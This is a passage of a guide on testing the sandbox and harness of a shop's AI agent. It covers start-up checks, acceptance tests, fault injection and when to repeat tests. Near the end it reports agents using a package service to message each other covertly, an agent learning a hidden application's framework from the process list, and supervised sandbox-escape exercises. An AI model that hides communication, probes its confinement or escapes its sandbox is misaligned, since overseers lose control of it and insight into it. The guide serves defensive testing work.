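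The researchers ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems, which uses gVisor and blocks almost all network traffic. The tests failed to contact any outside service or shut anything down, but they could read environment variables containing keys, which prompted a review of whether the container needed those variables. The network and shutdown tests succeeded on a researcher's laptop with no sandbox.

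SandboxEval marks a test "Denied" if it doesn't produce its expected result, so a buggy test can make a sandbox look secure. The laptop run helps rule this out because it shows that the network tests work when nothing blocks them. A team should also run each of its own tests once in an environment where it ought to succeed.

Rabin and colleagues tried the suite on only one sandboxed platform. It also covers only security, and wouldn't detect a wrong version of pandas.

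### A check that can stop the agent from starting

For the shop, a start-up check could look like this:

```python
import os, socket, sys
import pandas as pd

problems = []
if pd.__version__ != "2.2.3":
    problems.append("wrong pandas version")
if os.getuid() != 1000:
    problems.append("wrong account")
if not os.access("/work/orders.csv", os.R_OK):
    problems.append("orders.csv is missing or unreadable")
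if os.access("/work/orders.csv", os.W_OK):
    problems.append("orders.csv is writable")
try:
    socket.create_connection(("203.0.113.10", 443), timeout=3).close()
    problems.append("the network is open")
except OSError:
    pass
if problems:
    sys.exit("; ".join(problems))
```

The harness runs this file with the strict Docker command for gross.py, changing only the file name, and starts the agent only if the exit code is 0. If pandas is missing, the import fails and the exit code is 1.

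The address 203.0.113.10 stands for a server that the team runs outside the sandbox. The server must accept connections from outside the sandbox, or the connection would fail even on an open network and the check would wrongly pass. The check uses a numeric address because a blocked name lookup could make an open network look blocked. A sandbox with an allowlist also needs a test that each permitted host responds.

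*RecreationWorld* (2026), Alibaba's collection of environments in which agents rebuild existing applications, uses a similar probe. The probe runs under the same account as the agent and confirms that the account can't read protected folders and can write to the workspace. On Windows, it also confirms that the account can reach the model's service and, if a suitable test address exists, that it can't reach a forbidden address. A failed probe counts as an infrastructure failure, so it doesn't lower the model's score. If its own probe fails, the shop's harness could report "sandbox_unavailable" and alert a developer, because retrying won't correct a wrong setting.

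In OpenAI's hosted sandboxes, a team can run the check as a setup command, because the agent doesn't start if a setup command fails. The check can cover packages and input files, since OpenAI prepares both before running setup commands. The reply to the request that creates a session means only that setup has begun, so the application should wait for the status to change from "provisioning" to "connected" or "failed".

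If every session starts from a template with the network disabled, a mistake in one session's settings can't enable network access. The template could still be wrong, so the network check remains useful. The team should also run the check once as an ordinary tool call, because setup commands may run with different permissions from the agent's later commands.

### Acceptance tests for the shop

A start-up check has to be quick because it delays every session. Slower tests can run before each release. These assume a limit of 60 seconds and 2 GB:

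| Test | Expected result |
| - | - |
| Run gross.py on the normal orders.csv | Output of 200, exit code 0, status "completed" |
| Contact the team's outside server | The connection fails at once, and the server receives nothing |
| Look for a dummy key that the team placed in the harness's environment | The program doesn't find it |
| Try to add a line to orders.csv | An error, and the file's hash stays the same |
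| Start a child process, then loop forever in both | Both processes end after about 60 seconds, with status "time_limit" |
| Request 4 GB of memory | Status "memory_limit", and other containers keep running |
| Import a package that isn't in the image | Status "program_error", and standard error names the package |
| Put "pending" in the amount column and run the program that catches the exception and prints 0 | Exit code 0, but the output check rejects the total |
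| Supply only two of the three orders | The output check reports that the program did not read every order |
| Leave last week's report.pdf in the folder and make this week's report program fail | The application sends no report |
| Look for one customer's file from another customer's session | The file doesn't exist there |

After each test, someone should confirm that the log outside the sandbox contains the code, the status and the cause.

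A sandbox that blocked everything would pass most of the security tests, so a team also needs to test ordinary requests that should succeed. One such request is too few, and the set should include charts, reports and large files. *Permission Denied* (2026) does this with an existing set of coding tasks. It adds limits on network, files and privileges, then measures how success and cost change compared with an unrestricted environment.

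A team also needs to check that its tests can detect faults. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes a research system that had to pass 219 tests, covering 64 requirements, before its main experiment. AI agents wrote the tests from a frozen list, and the tests also detected 52 deliberately introduced defects. The shop's team can do the same on a small scale by opening the network in a spare sandbox and confirming that the network test fails. Wu found the 67 empty checks in a similar way.

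### Breaking things on purpose

People write the programs in these acceptance tests, so the results don't show how an agent will respond when something breaks. To find out, a team can use fault injection, which means causing failures deliberately and observing what follows. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) gives the example of Netflix's ChaosMonkey, which shuts down servers at random to make sure the system replaces them. For the shop's agent, a copy of the system with invented orders is safer, because a fault in the live product could give a real owner a wrong total.

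Teams usually inject faults through a layer of software between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a run, the layer can delay it, return an error, or change the result, for example from 200 to 150. The layer should record every fault it causes so nobody mistakes a staged failure for a real one. Kraishan tested such a layer before using it and confirmed that clean runs had no faults and that each fault occurred exactly once.

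Tests with agents also need repeated runs. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A team that compares one faulted run with one clean run may blame the fault for ordinary variation.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines repeated runs, reworded requests and injected faults. It measures the chance that all the repeated runs succeed, so small failure rates add up, as they do with time limits.

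Rewording requests with synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate from 96.9% to 88.1%. The shop's tests should therefore include requests for "takings before refunds" as well as "gross sales".

The comparison between fault types is much weaker. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limiting. Gupta concludes that rate limiting does the most harm, but each fault type had only 80 runs, so the gap is only four runs. Both models in the study are also old.

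Later suites are meant to have more realistic faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) studies tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to outside tools, and bases its mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public projects. About 71% were open errors, 19% were wrong or damaged results and 10% were delays or missing replies. Silent failures may be more common than in these reports, because users can report only the problems they notice.

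With this mix, the average score for completing a task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The larger of the two models didn't keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, and the agent framework seemed to matter more than model size. Both models were open and from the same family, so the result may not apply to others.

No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to contain one, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Excluding those runs increased the measured drop from 60% to 67%. A team that doesn't check whether its faults took effect may overestimate how well the agent copes with them.

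*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool that reports success without making the requested change. For the shop, this would be a payment service that confirms a refund but never sends it. The study also recorded when the agent could have discovered the truth. In 44 runs across all the fault types, the agent relied on false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27.

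The repair depends on whether the agent had seen that the refund was missing before it replied to the owner. If it had, it ignored the evidence. If it looked only after replying, the harness could check the payment record before releasing the reply.

Fault injection can also test the log. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) measures whether diagnostic tools, including models, can find an injected fault from the record of a run. AgentChaos (2026), which injects faults into the model's replies, reports that cut-off replies were among the most harmful faults and that diagnosis was right only 4.3% of the time. For a simple version, the shop can give an engineer the log of a run with an injected fault and see whether the engineer can identify the fault.

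### When to repeat the tests

| Change | What to repeat |
| - | - |
| New image or package version | All acceptance tests, and saved requests on the old and new images |
| New model | Saved requests, reworded requests, injected faults and a review of what the code can reach |
| New allowlist entry | Network tests, including an attempt to upload dummy data to the new destination |
| New harness, host system or limits | All acceptance tests |
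| No known change | The start-up check for every session, and all acceptance tests weekly |

The weekly run is for changes that the team didn't make, such as an update to a provider's service.

A better model does not necessarily need less testing. *MAS-FIRE* (2026) injected faults into multi-agent systems and found that stronger models did not always handle them better. A stronger model may also find a gap in the sandbox that an earlier one missed.

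Anthropic asks organisations that run its cybersecurity tests to let the model under test examine the sandbox first. The model reviews the configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, the model has no internet access, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one. Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox at length, because a test that runs thousands of times gives a model many chances to find a rare flaw.

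The full exercise is probably excessive for a shop's agent that runs in a well-established hosted sandbox. Having the new model review the configuration takes much less work, and a person can then test any weakness it reports. A company that builds its own sandbox for many customers has a better reason to do the full exercise.

### What a pass leaves open

A test covers only the routes that someone thought to include. In one *RecreationWorld* run, an agent was supposed to rebuild an application without seeing its internals. File permissions stopped the agent from reading the application's files, but the list of running processes revealed which software framework the application used. The agent gained little from this and scored poorly, but a test that checked only file permissions would have missed the leak.

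Even many successful runs can't rule out a rare failure. If an agent handles a fault correctly in all 50 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%.

A program can also produce correct numbers from the wrong analysis. Wu and colleagues reviewed programs for electricity grids that had already passed a numerical check. The programs performed the requested analysis in 88% of cases with the researchers' full method, and in 66% when the model had only repaired its code after errors. For the shop, a program that subtracts refunds instead of counting them as zero will still give the right gross sales for any week without a refund.

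Permissions are harder to test, because a model may use them for something nobody intended. A test of downloads would have passed in OpenAI's sandboxes, even though agents there used the package service to leave each other messages. Before release, a team can remove permissions one at a time and rerun its ordinary requests after each removal. If every request still works, the permission can stay off until a real task needs it.
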